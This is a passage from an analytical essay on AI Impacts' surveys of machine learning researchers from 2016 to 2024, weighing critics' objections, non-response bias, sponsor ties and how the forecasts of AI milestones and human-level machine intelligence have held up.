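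The plane comparison is also a poor model of the choice in some ways. Aircraft engineers can draw on crash records and test flights, but nobody has a record of what happens after HLMI. A passenger about to board needs an answer now, whereas respondents gave HLMI only an even chance of existing by 2059. The comparison also leaves out the benefits that could be lost by staying on the ground, though respondents gave an extremely good outcome an average chance of 24%. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will count the deaths during a delay as part of C.

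A 10% chance is still not negligible. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field's inaction comes less from confidence in a good outcome than from a habit of assuming one until overwhelming evidence appears. It compares this habit to early coverage of COVID-19, when newspapers warned readers against panic. In the essay's view, a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and keep people at home for months deserved its own headline. The comparison works well for precautions that require little sacrifice but less well for a long halt to AI development, because the greater the sacrifice, the more it matters whether the 10% figure is better than a guess.

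### What sceptics could take from the same page

The survey also contained many reassuring figures. AI Impacts had reported that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and, in the same paragraph, that 25% gave it no chance. Most of the quotations above include the first figure but not the second. Kelsey Piper of Vox gave both in *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024). She wrote that the most notable result of the 2016 survey, apart from the extinction answers, was how much the experts disagreed.

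A sceptic who cites only the 25% makes the same kind of selection in the other direction. These roughly 140 people probably did not all think disaster was impossible. In AI Impacts' answers to critics, Grace says she suspects that many who entered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. It is accurate to say that a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, but "a quarter of AI researchers say it can't happen" would be as loose as some of the advocates' versions.

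On average, respondents also gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 50% and the two bad ones 31%. These numbers count against the idea that AI researchers as a group expect doom. They do not rebut the argument about the plane, because passengers should refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing even though it will probably land safely. The good outcomes are still relevant to that argument, as a reason to think that delay would mean missing out on benefits.

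Sceptics could also cite the late dates. Oren Etzioni had used expert dates to play down the risk in 2016, and in 2023 sceptics could point to 2059. The figure that would have helped them most, an even chance of full automation of labor only by 2164, was not yet public. It makes little sense, though, to accept a researcher's forecast of when HLMI will arrive but dismiss the same researcher's view of what it might do as speculation. If anything, the dates deserve less trust than some sceptics would like, because they shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded.

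Some critics of Tegmark's claim pointed out that only 149 people, a fifth of the respondents, had answered the broad question. The count is correct, and Tegmark's readers should have had it. But it does not mean that the other four fifths refused to answer, since only a random part of the sample saw the question. The small number makes the result less precise but does not bias it towards people who were worried about AI.

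### Whether such a probability means anything

Other sceptics rejected the numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their objections after AI Impacts published the results of its larger 2023 survey, which repeated the 2022 questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He complained that many of them, "as in previous years", took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

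He is right that the five-outcome question assumed HLMI would exist, and this makes the 48% figure weaker evidence of concern. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of ending extremely badly if it does, puts the overall chance of that disaster at 5%. AI Impacts would still have counted this person among the 48%. But the objection does not explain away the concern, because the two questions about extinction or disempowerment contained no such assumption and their medians were no lower.

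Dietterich exaggerated when he said that almost any result could sound alarming. The five-outcome question offered as many good outcomes as bad ones, and respondents could assign all their probability to the good ones. If nearly all of them had given the worst outcome 0%, advocates would have had no alarming figure to quote.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He called it "baseless speculation about human extinction" that did not specify a mechanism. The broad question did lack a mechanism, but the control question named a cause, though only in outline, and produced higher estimates. A more detailed scenario might lower the estimates by showing respondents how many things would have to go wrong, or raise them further by making disaster easier to picture.

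Van Erven also feared that such vague ideas obscure more urgent, existing problems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, raised a similar concern about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded AI Impacts and other work on AI risk. She said that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI regulation. These objections concern how people use the figures, and could be right even if every respondent had answered carefully. Grace replied that the different concerns do not compete and together give reason to be careful. She has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

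The magazine's headline makes a stronger claim than the critics quoted in the article. Saying that a survey exaggerates a risk requires knowing roughly how large the risk is. Dietterich and van Erven argued that the respondents had no way of knowing this, in which case, for all anyone could say, the true chance is as likely to be above their answers as below them. Anyone who holds that view cannot cite the 25% who answered zero either, because zero is also an estimate of that chance.

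Dietterich objected that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". The survey's format gives his objection some support, since it took about 15 minutes and covered many other subjects. People still make the same complaint about the odds AI researchers give in public. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who give such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The article also uses a version of the plane analogy in which Boeing's head of safety announces the odds before takeoff.

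If respondents who answered 10% only meant "I don't know", the calculation with p lacks its first number, but the comparison with the plane keeps some of its force. Passengers do not need an exact figure to refuse a flight when the maker's own staff cannot say that the plane is safe, and aviation regulators require the manufacturer to show that it is. On this version of the argument, the survey matters because so few respondents were confident that nothing would go badly wrong, whatever numbers they chose. However, many new technologies would fail such a test at the start, so defenders of the argument need to explain why AI should face a stricter standard. The obvious answer is the severity of the possible harm, but that again raises the question of how likely the harm is.

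Grace defends the survey on more modest grounds. People had often assumed or claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Even rough guesses are enough to show that the claim was false. She also argues that governments have to guess how large a technology's harms and benefits will be when they decide whether to rush or regulate it. Without trustworthy models, she says, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

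Her first reason holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, because it depends only on what researchers think. The second holds only if knowing how to build AI systems helps people foresee their effects on society, which the survey cannot establish.

Grace calls the figures rough estimates and does not ask anyone to base policy on their exact values. She writes that the best response is often "urgent more dedicated analysis" of the dangers they suggest. Dietterich similarly wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. They disagree about whether surveys help to bring that about. Grace thinks it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, while Dietterich thinks that asking how much people should worry takes the place of the analysis.

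## Who answered, and whether it biased the results

In each of the three conference surveys, about four in five of the researchers who received an invitation never replied. Anyone who cites the results as the views of "AI researchers" assumes that those who didn't reply would have answered much as the respondents did.

That assumption may be right. If the people who replied were a random fifth of those invited, their answers would be as reliable as those of any random sample of the same size. A low response rate biases the results only if people's decision to reply is related to the opinions the survey asks about.

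### What eighty missing answers could change

Suppose a team invites 100 researchers and 20 reply. Of those 20, 14 want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That is 70%, close to the 69% in the 2022 survey. The true share among all 100 depends on the other 80:

| Share of the 80 who want more safety research | People | True share among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 14% |
| 45% | 36 | 50% |
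| 60% | 48 | 62% |
| 70%, the same as those who replied | 56 | 70% |
| 100% | 80 | 94% |

The error is the share of people who did not reply, multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two groups:

observed share − true share = 0.8 × (share among those who replied − share among those who did not).

Suppose a survey goes to 100 researchers, 20 reply, and 70% of those want more safety research. If 60% of the 80 who didn't reply also want more, the survey overstates the true share by 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points. Without any assumption about those 80, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. If 80 people had replied instead of 20, with the same 70% in favor, the range would have been 56% to 76%.

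Ordinary sampling error is small by comparison. Grace and colleagues report that 263 people answered the question about safety research in 2022, which would give a margin of error of about six percentage points if they were a random sample.

The extremes in the table are not realistic. For a true share of 50% supporting safety research to look like 70%, supporters would have to be more than twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Out of 100 people, 14 of the 50 supporters would have replied (28%), but only 6 of the other 50 (12%).

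### How respondents differed from the rest

After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 researchers who had not replied. (Elsewhere they count 352 respondents, and they do not explain the difference.)

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
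| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

Grace and her colleagues called the differences between respondents and non-respondents small. That is fair for the regional differences, which could all be due to chance, but less so for the rest. A few highly cited researchers can distort an average, so the team also averaged the logarithms of the citation counts, which reduces the influence of such outliers. Converted back, these averages are roughly 365 citations for respondents and 600 for non-respondents, so a few outliers don't explain the whole gap. The figures for women also imply that men were nearly twice as likely to reply.

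Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in their 2019 survey. Respondents had lower h-indexes and were more likely to work in universities than non-respondents. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The share of men was almost the same in both groups, at 91% and 89%. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

The closest evidence about who answered in 2022 comes from the 2023 survey, which used nearly the same questions. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract says most groups responded at similar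 rates, which understates these differences.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored a survey invitation in 2023 because she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys are more likely to attract people who have few e-mails to answer or are keen to be heard, "so more junior people". The respondents were indeed more junior than those who didn't reply.

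### Whether the differences matter

A shortage of senior researchers biases a result only if their opinions differ from those of other researchers. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citations had a detectable effect on forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The best figures for opinions on risk are from 2023, when 57.8% of all respondents, and 59.0% of those with 1,000 or more citations, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

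Senior researchers, those with at least 1,000 citations, were only 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. If they made up a quarter of respondents, their share of those contacted would be about 36%. Giving them that weight would raise the 57.8% to about 58.0%, too small a change to matter.

Researchers with 20 or more years in their current field differed more, with only 48.0% giving the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If this group was also the least likely to reply, the survey slightly overstated the field's concern. Mitchell's other worry, that junior people's answers are less wise, is harder to assess because nobody knows yet which answers are right.

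The regional differences could have mattered more, since in 2016 the forecasts of people who had studied in Asia and in North America were 44 years apart. But to match everyone invited, only about three in every hundred respondents would have to be swapped from the North American group to the Asian one. That would bring the forecast forward by roughly

0.03 × 44 ≈ 1.3 years.

Correcting for any of these traits therefore changes the results very little, but traits that nobody measured could still have biased them. Two researchers could have the same age, sex, nationality and number of citations, and similar university jobs, but differ in their views on AI risk. If one thinks talk of AI risk is silly and deletes the invitation, while the other worries about it and replies, the survey counts only the worried one, and comparing their backgrounds would not reveal the bias. Grace and colleagues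 acknowledged this limit in 2016, when they ruled out a large bias from the traits they had measured but not from other causes.

Detecting non-response bias requires learning what the people who didn't respond think. Müller and Bostrom tried to do this in their earlier survey by pressing non-respondents to reply, but got only three more answers. None of the conference surveys measured the opinions of non-respondents.

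### Whether the survey attracted people already interested in AI risk

In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues offered these figures as indirect evidence against the idea that many respondents had an ideological interest in the subject.

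The argument is reasonable but depends on counting only the top answer. In the 2016 survey, 8% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI, but another 31% had thought about it "a lot". There are also no comparable figures for nonrespondents. If only 15% of them had thought about the subject at least "a lot", compared with 39% of respondents, the respondents would be an unusually interested group.

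That would bias the risk estimates if interested people are more worried, but the published figures for 2023 conflict on whether they are. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about social effects gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little. In another, the median estimate is 5% both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. The two tables cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group answer more than 10%, the group's median must also be more than 10%.

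Even if the more worrying table is correct, it would not overturn the results. If 40% of respondents belonged to the more interested group, but that group made up only 20% of everyone invited, correcting for this would lower the share who gave the worst outcome more than a 10% chance from 49% to 41%.

The gap between men and women in 2016 gives another way to judge how large the bias might be. It shows that one group of researchers can be about 1.8 times as likely to reply as another. If worried people were keener to reply by the same factor, the true figures for 2022 would be noticeably lower than the published ones:

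| Result in 2022 | Published | If these people were 1.8 times as likely to reply | If they were 1.8 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 69% | 55% | 80% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 34% | 62% |

In the middle column, a majority would still favour more safety research, but the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would fall from "nearly half" to about a third. The last column shows the opposite bias, which could arise if worried researchers are busier, for example, or dislike putting a number on a catastrophe.

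Changes over time are easier to defend than single results. If supporters of safety research were equally overrepresented in 2016 and 2022, most of the bias would cancel when comparing the two surveys. For response bias alone to explain the rise in support from 49% to 69%, supporters' willingness to reply, relative to everyone else's, would have had to more than double in six years.

The evidence for a rise in extreme pessimism is weaker. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance grew from 3% to 9%, but that 9% was about 50 people. About 34 extra replies from very worried researchers would have been enough to produce the increase.

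### How the organisers tried to avoid a skewed group

The organisers kept their invitations vague so that people's views on AI risk would not affect whether they replied. The 2016 invitation did not name the subject, the 2022 one described it only in broad terms, and the 2023 one described it as "the future of AI progress", a phrase that does not mention risk.

This precaution weakened as the surveys became better known. The 2023 e-mails linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the organisers and their institutions. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that recipients who looked into the survey, or had heard of it, could find out what it was about.

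The organisers kept the questionnaires short, at about 12 to 17 minutes, and offered rewards, partly to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. In 2019, one in ten respondents won a $250 gift card in a lottery, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2022, AI Impacts offered most people a guaranteed payment.

In 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money had a substantially higher response rate, as Grace and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone. Comparing the two groups' early answers might show whether people who reply only when offered money have different views, though each group had only about 1,000 members, most of whom probably did not reply.

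Even with a vague invitation and a payment, people can still leave once they see the questions, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023. He objected to the questions' perspective on AI risk, which makes him a clear example of non-response related to opinion. Mitchell's dislike of unsolicited e-mail, by contrast, had no obvious connection with her views on extinction.

In 2023, 2,778 people responded to the survey and another 492 opened it but answered nothing. If all 492 had, like Dietterich, objected to the questions, and would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, including them would lower the share who gave it at least 10% from 38% to 32%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some of the 492 must have left because they were busy or bored. However, the calculation leaves out people who recognised the survey and never opened it.

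In 2022, only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Some of those who left early may have disliked the questions, and their missing answers could have biased the results of the later parts, just as missing answers from people who ignored the invitation could.

### Small counts that do not come from refusal

In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers. Of these, 738 responded, and 149 answered the broad question about extinction or disempowerment. Dividing 149 by 4,271 gives 3.5%, but this treats every missing answer as a refusal, as critics have sometimes done.

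Only 149 of the 738 respondents answered the question, mostly because AI Impacts assigned questions at random, which favours neither worried nor unworried people. The 3,533 people who never responded chose not to, and that choice could be related to their opinions. If AI Impacts had asked all 738 respondents the question, the margin of error would have been smaller, but any bias from the 3,533 would have remained.

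People seldom skipped a question they saw. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2023 most often skipped the question about how many years it would be until machines could replace AI researchers, but 90.3% still answered it. Respondents had to answer the five-outcome question to continue, so its near-perfect response rate in 2023 does not show that everyone was happy to answer it.

The 2019 survey is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues left 214 of their 524 responses out of the forecasts because they contained no answers to the forecasting questions. These people may have skipped the questions, given up early, or received one of the faulty forms that lacked some questions. The forecasts come from 296 people, or 11% of those invited, but that figure may reflect the faulty forms as well as people's willingness to make a forecast.

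In 2023, AI Impacts responded to complaints about small numbers of respondents by inviting about 20,000 people. It got almost four times as many responses as in 2022, but the response rate fell from 17% to 15%. A larger sample reduces random error but not non-response bias. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as others, inviting five times as many people will still overrepresent them just as much.

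Grace and colleagues also pointed out that these response rates are normal. They cited an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but larger mailing lists had lower rates, with about 10% expected for a list of more than 20,000 people. This shows researchers were not unusually hostile to the survey, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased result.

### The researchers nobody invited

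Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences about the ethics of AI. In Scientific American, she named the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI Impacts would not have invited someone who publishes only at these conferences, so even a 100% response rate would not have included their views.

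In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its list of venues beyond NeurIPS and ICML by adding three conferences and a journal, some of which cover AI more generally. Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at the two original conferences answered very similarly to those who had not. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months. Their dates for full automation of labor differed by about six years, a small gap for an event both groups put around a century away.

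This makes it less likely that the earlier surveys were misleading because they covered only two machine learning conferences. It doesn't answer Mitchell's objection, because the new venues were also mainly technical. Researchers who study discrimination or privacy might well give extinction a lower probability, or reject the question.

Adding ethics researchers would probably change the overall figures only modestly, because they would be a minority of respondents. In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If a tenth of the respondents had been ethics researchers, and only 10% of those researchers had given that answer, the figure would have been about 44%.

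Her objection matters more for how people use the results. The organisers set out to survey people who publish technical research, so leaving out FAccT is defensible. But when a newspaper presents the respondents as experts on what AI will do to society, it matters that the organisers did not invite people who study its social effects for a living.

### Ties to organisations concerned with AI risk

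The surveys also had sponsors and organisers with a known interest in the subject. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues thanked Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project for their support, and Bostrom "for inspiring this work". Three of the five team members worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

The 2019 survey had similar ties. Three of the six people who wrote *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The first version of their paper, which covered only the 2023 survey, named Open Philanthropy alone.

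Scientific American reported that these links, including money from Effective Altruism Funds, had led some researchers to suspect that the movement influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions on existential risk. Grace replied that it was hard to answer a complaint about who she and her colleagues are, and joked that she could denounce effective altruism. She also said she did not know what all her colleagues believed about existential risk, and that opinions at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think".

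Her reply addresses the staff's motives, but people with mixed opinions can still write a slanted questionnaire. The sponsors' interest is easiest to see in the choice of subjects. In 2022, for example, AI Impacts added two questions about extinction or disempowerment but had no similar question devoted to great benefits. A team with other concerns might have asked more about discrimination or jobs. The choice of subjects affects which findings reach the public, but it does not make the answers false.

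Zhang's team preregistered its analysis plan for the 2019 survey, as AI Impacts did for the 2023 one. AI Impacts also published its questions and anonymised data, so critics who suspect bias can redo the analysis. They could also test for slanted wording by giving a different version to another random group of researchers, ideally with a different sponsor.

Sponsorship may also affect who replies. The 2023 invitations named AI Impacts, the University of Oxford and the University of Bonn, and sceptics who recognised AI Impacts may have deleted the message. Publishing the data cannot correct for this, because the data doesn't include answers from people who didn't reply. An organisation with no position on AI risk could test for the effect by sending the same questionnaire to a random half of the list under its own name.

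## How later surveys and events have tested the results, 2023–2026

Ten years after the 2016 survey, enough of its forecast dates have passed to compare some predictions with events. Grace and colleagues anticipated this, noting that the nearer milestones would show how reliable individual experts were. The opinions about risk are harder to check because nobody has built high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But AI Impacts has asked researchers the same questions twice since 2022, and other groups have asked their own.

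### Seven milestones ten years on

The 2016 respondents dated 32 narrow achievements. The table takes seven of them and counts the years from June 2016:

| Milestone | 50% date forecast in 2016 | What has happened | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (start of 2020) | Pluribus beat top players in July 2019 | About six months too late |
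| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 5.6 years (start of 2022) | Researchers still gave it a future date in October 2023 | Probably too early |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years (early 2025) | Agent57 passed a human benchmark in March 2020 | About five years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 years (start of 2026) | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 | About three years too late |
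| Write a New York Times best-seller | 33 years (2049) | No clear test so far | Unknown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years (2050) | Very probably within reach by October 2026 | Probably more than 20 years too late |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 43.4 years (late 2059) | OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written papers in October 2026 | Probably decades too late |

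The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT could write a competent history essay in seconds, and because the text was new, a detector that looks for copied passages would find few. Teachers might dispute whether those first essays deserved high grades, but later versions of ChatGPT wrote better ones well before 2026.

The mathematics milestone requires a system to come up with theorems as well as prove them, and to do so "routinely and autonomously". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a collection of 722 mathematical papers by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection in its discussion of the profession's future.

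Producing that many papers should count as routine. But referees at top journals also judge whether a theorem is interesting, which Lean cannot do. They had not had time to assess the collection when people began asking whether the milestone had been met. Even if they reject most of the papers, a forecast of late 2059 now looks far too cautious. The Putnam competition is easier, since its problems have known solutions, so a system that can prove new theorems should be able to match the best undergraduates who enter.

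The 2019 respondents had already moved in the right direction, giving much earlier dates for the Putnam competition and the best-seller. The median-parameters method that Baobao Zhang's team used also changes how wrong the 2016 forecasts look. It puts the 2016 forecast for Atari in late 2033 instead of early 2025, making it more than 13 years too late rather than five.

### Which way the errors ran

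Most of the forecasts on this list were too late, but the list makes that result likely. By 2026, events can show that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but only forecasts with near dates could also have proved too early.

Zhang's team avoided this problem by scoring all the 2016 forecasts up to January 2022. By then two milestones had been reached, compared with an expected 3.9. The forecasts were therefore slightly too early, but chance could explain the shortfall. If the milestones were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be at most √3.9, or about 2. They are not fully independent, because a single advance, such as a better language model, can bring several at once, and this makes a total well above or below 3.9 more likely.

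The definition of "feasible" also makes it much easier to prove that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A milestone counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it, whether or not any laboratory tried. Reaching a milestone therefore proves that it was feasible, but if nobody reaches it, the laboratories may have lacked either the ability or the interest. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, for instance, and a test of the best-seller milestone would have to separate the quality of a novel from the publicity around it.

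Of the forecasts here, the one for folding laundry is the most likely to have been too early. In October 2023, nearly two years after the date forecast in 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' next survey still put the task among those likely to become feasible within ten years. This suggests the forecast was too early but doesn't prove it, because the same respondents also gave future dates for poker, which AI had arguably already mastered.

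Grace and colleagues report that researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks compared, and earlier dates for only three. These later dates do not necessarily mean that the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic. The team asked again about every 2016 task, whether or not they thought it had already been done, and respondents answered in years from now, so they could not give a date in the past. At least seven of the 32 original dates had passed before October 2023. Any of those seven included in the comparison could only move later, even if a machine had reached the milestone years before.

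The occupations don't have that problem, because none of the dates forecast for them in 2016 had passed. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for machines taking over from truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but earlier dates for AI researchers. Together with the milestones, this suggests that the 2016 respondents overestimated progress in machines that handle the physical world and underestimated progress in those that work with words and symbols. The pattern is based on a handful of cases, and the date forecast for truck drivers, 2027, has yet to arrive.

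The 2016 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2025, and it did not exist by then. Events correctly given a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten, so this outcome is almost no evidence about the accuracy of the 50% date of 2061.

### The date moves in 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey between 5 and 24 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. It had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two. Authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so adding venues does not explain the change in forecast dates. Critics faulted the sample for other omissions.

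Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, after shifting by only a year between 2016 and 2022. The equivalent date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among respondents who were given the fixed-probabilities framing and found p-values of 0.0001 and 0.005, so chance is a poor explanation. The wording of the question still affected the HLMI forecasts, but even respondents given the framing that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both framings combined in 2022.

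Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, moving earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Someone who based an HLMI forecast on such tasks would have had little reason to bring it forward by 13 years. The researchers may have changed their general sense of how fast the field was moving, perhaps because of ChatGPT's first year, without revising their view of most tasks on the list.

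An indirect method, also used in 2016, gave a similar date. Projecting each respondent's own area forward at its past pace put human-level performance 19 years away for the median area. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI, but far from the 93 years they gave for full automation of labor.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events, also moved earlier. According to the same paper, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Metaculus defines AGI differently from HLMI, so the direction of the change can be compared with the surveys but the dates cannot.

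The 2023 survey therefore revised the 2016–2022 finding on timing. By late 2023, researchers had given up the earlier forecasts of 2059 and 2061, so quoting either date as what they expect is out of date.

### Joining the two questions

The survey still had headline dates 69 years apart for HLMI and full automation of labor, two events that ought to be nearly the same. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Tom Adamczewski addressed this problem by combining the answers to both questions. The original team had kept them separate, and the press had mostly quoted the earlier date.

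A rough calculation shows what combining them does. In 2023 the HLMI curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The full automation curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Counted from 2023, the wait for 50% is 6 times the wait for 10% on the first curve and about 6.6 times on the second, so the two have a similar shape on a logarithmic scale. If both are roughly lognormal and each gets equal weight, their average reaches 50% after

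√(24 × 93) ≈ 47 years,

or in about 2070. But 1,714 people answered about HLMI and only 774 about full automation. If every respondent counts equally, the HLMI curve gets 69% of the weight and the combined date comes forward to about 2060.

Weighting the two questions equally makes sense if they are imperfect measures of the same belief. Weighting respondents equally is harder to justify, because AI Impacts decided how many people saw each question and could have moved the combined date by a decade by changing the split. Both methods give a combined date well after 2047. The dates from both questions still moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but 2047 comes from only one of the questions, and the difference between their answers is a product of the questionnaire itself.

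### What researchers in 2023 thought of the risk

Opinions about risk changed less than the predicted dates. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean returned from 14% to its 2016 level of 9%. The share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell to 38% from a high of 48% in 2022, the source of the much-quoted "nearly half".

Hope and worry often belonged to the same people. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That makes

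0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 33%

of the whole sample, or about a third, who expected things to go well and saw a serious chance of disaster. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. Sorting researchers into two camps, as the lists of 2015 had done, would misdescribe most of them.

AI Impacts also added a third question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It matched the broad question about future AI advances but limited the danger to the next 100 years. The shares who gave at least a 10% chance were:

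| Question in 2023 | People | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The figure for 100 years was six points lower than the one for no deadline, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. It should be lower, because a deadline can only remove ways for the disaster to happen. The median stayed at 5%. Researchers who worried about AI apparently had this century or the few decades after it in mind, not the remote future. As a group, the respondents were consistent on these two questions, but not on the control question, where they gave a narrower danger the higher estimate.

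Support for AI safety research was about the same as in 2022, with 70% of respondents wanting society to give it more priority. Half the respondents saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems, but it made no difference to their answers. 54% called the problem in Stuart Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems, but most still did not consider it more valuable to work on today. These results confirm those of the 2022 survey, and five times as many people answered the question about safety research as in 2022.

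Advocates had cited the 2022 risk estimates in arguing for a slowdown. In a new question, AI Impacts asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of the respondents, 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% somewhat or much faster progress. If anything, then, researchers slightly preferred speeding up to slowing down. Only about a third favored a slowdown even when it would apply to everyone, which is the kind most likely to help.

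Respondents agreed more about other dangers. When Grace and colleagues listed 11 scenarios for the next 30 years, 86% thought that AI-assisted spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their people. The answers do not show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it would be terrible or because they thought it was likely.

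### The fourth survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The report's introductory page calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Set beside the earlier surveys, the main results look like this:

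| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment (broad question) | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, and nearly all of that shift came after the summer of 2022. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor had narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56, but the team still could not explain it.

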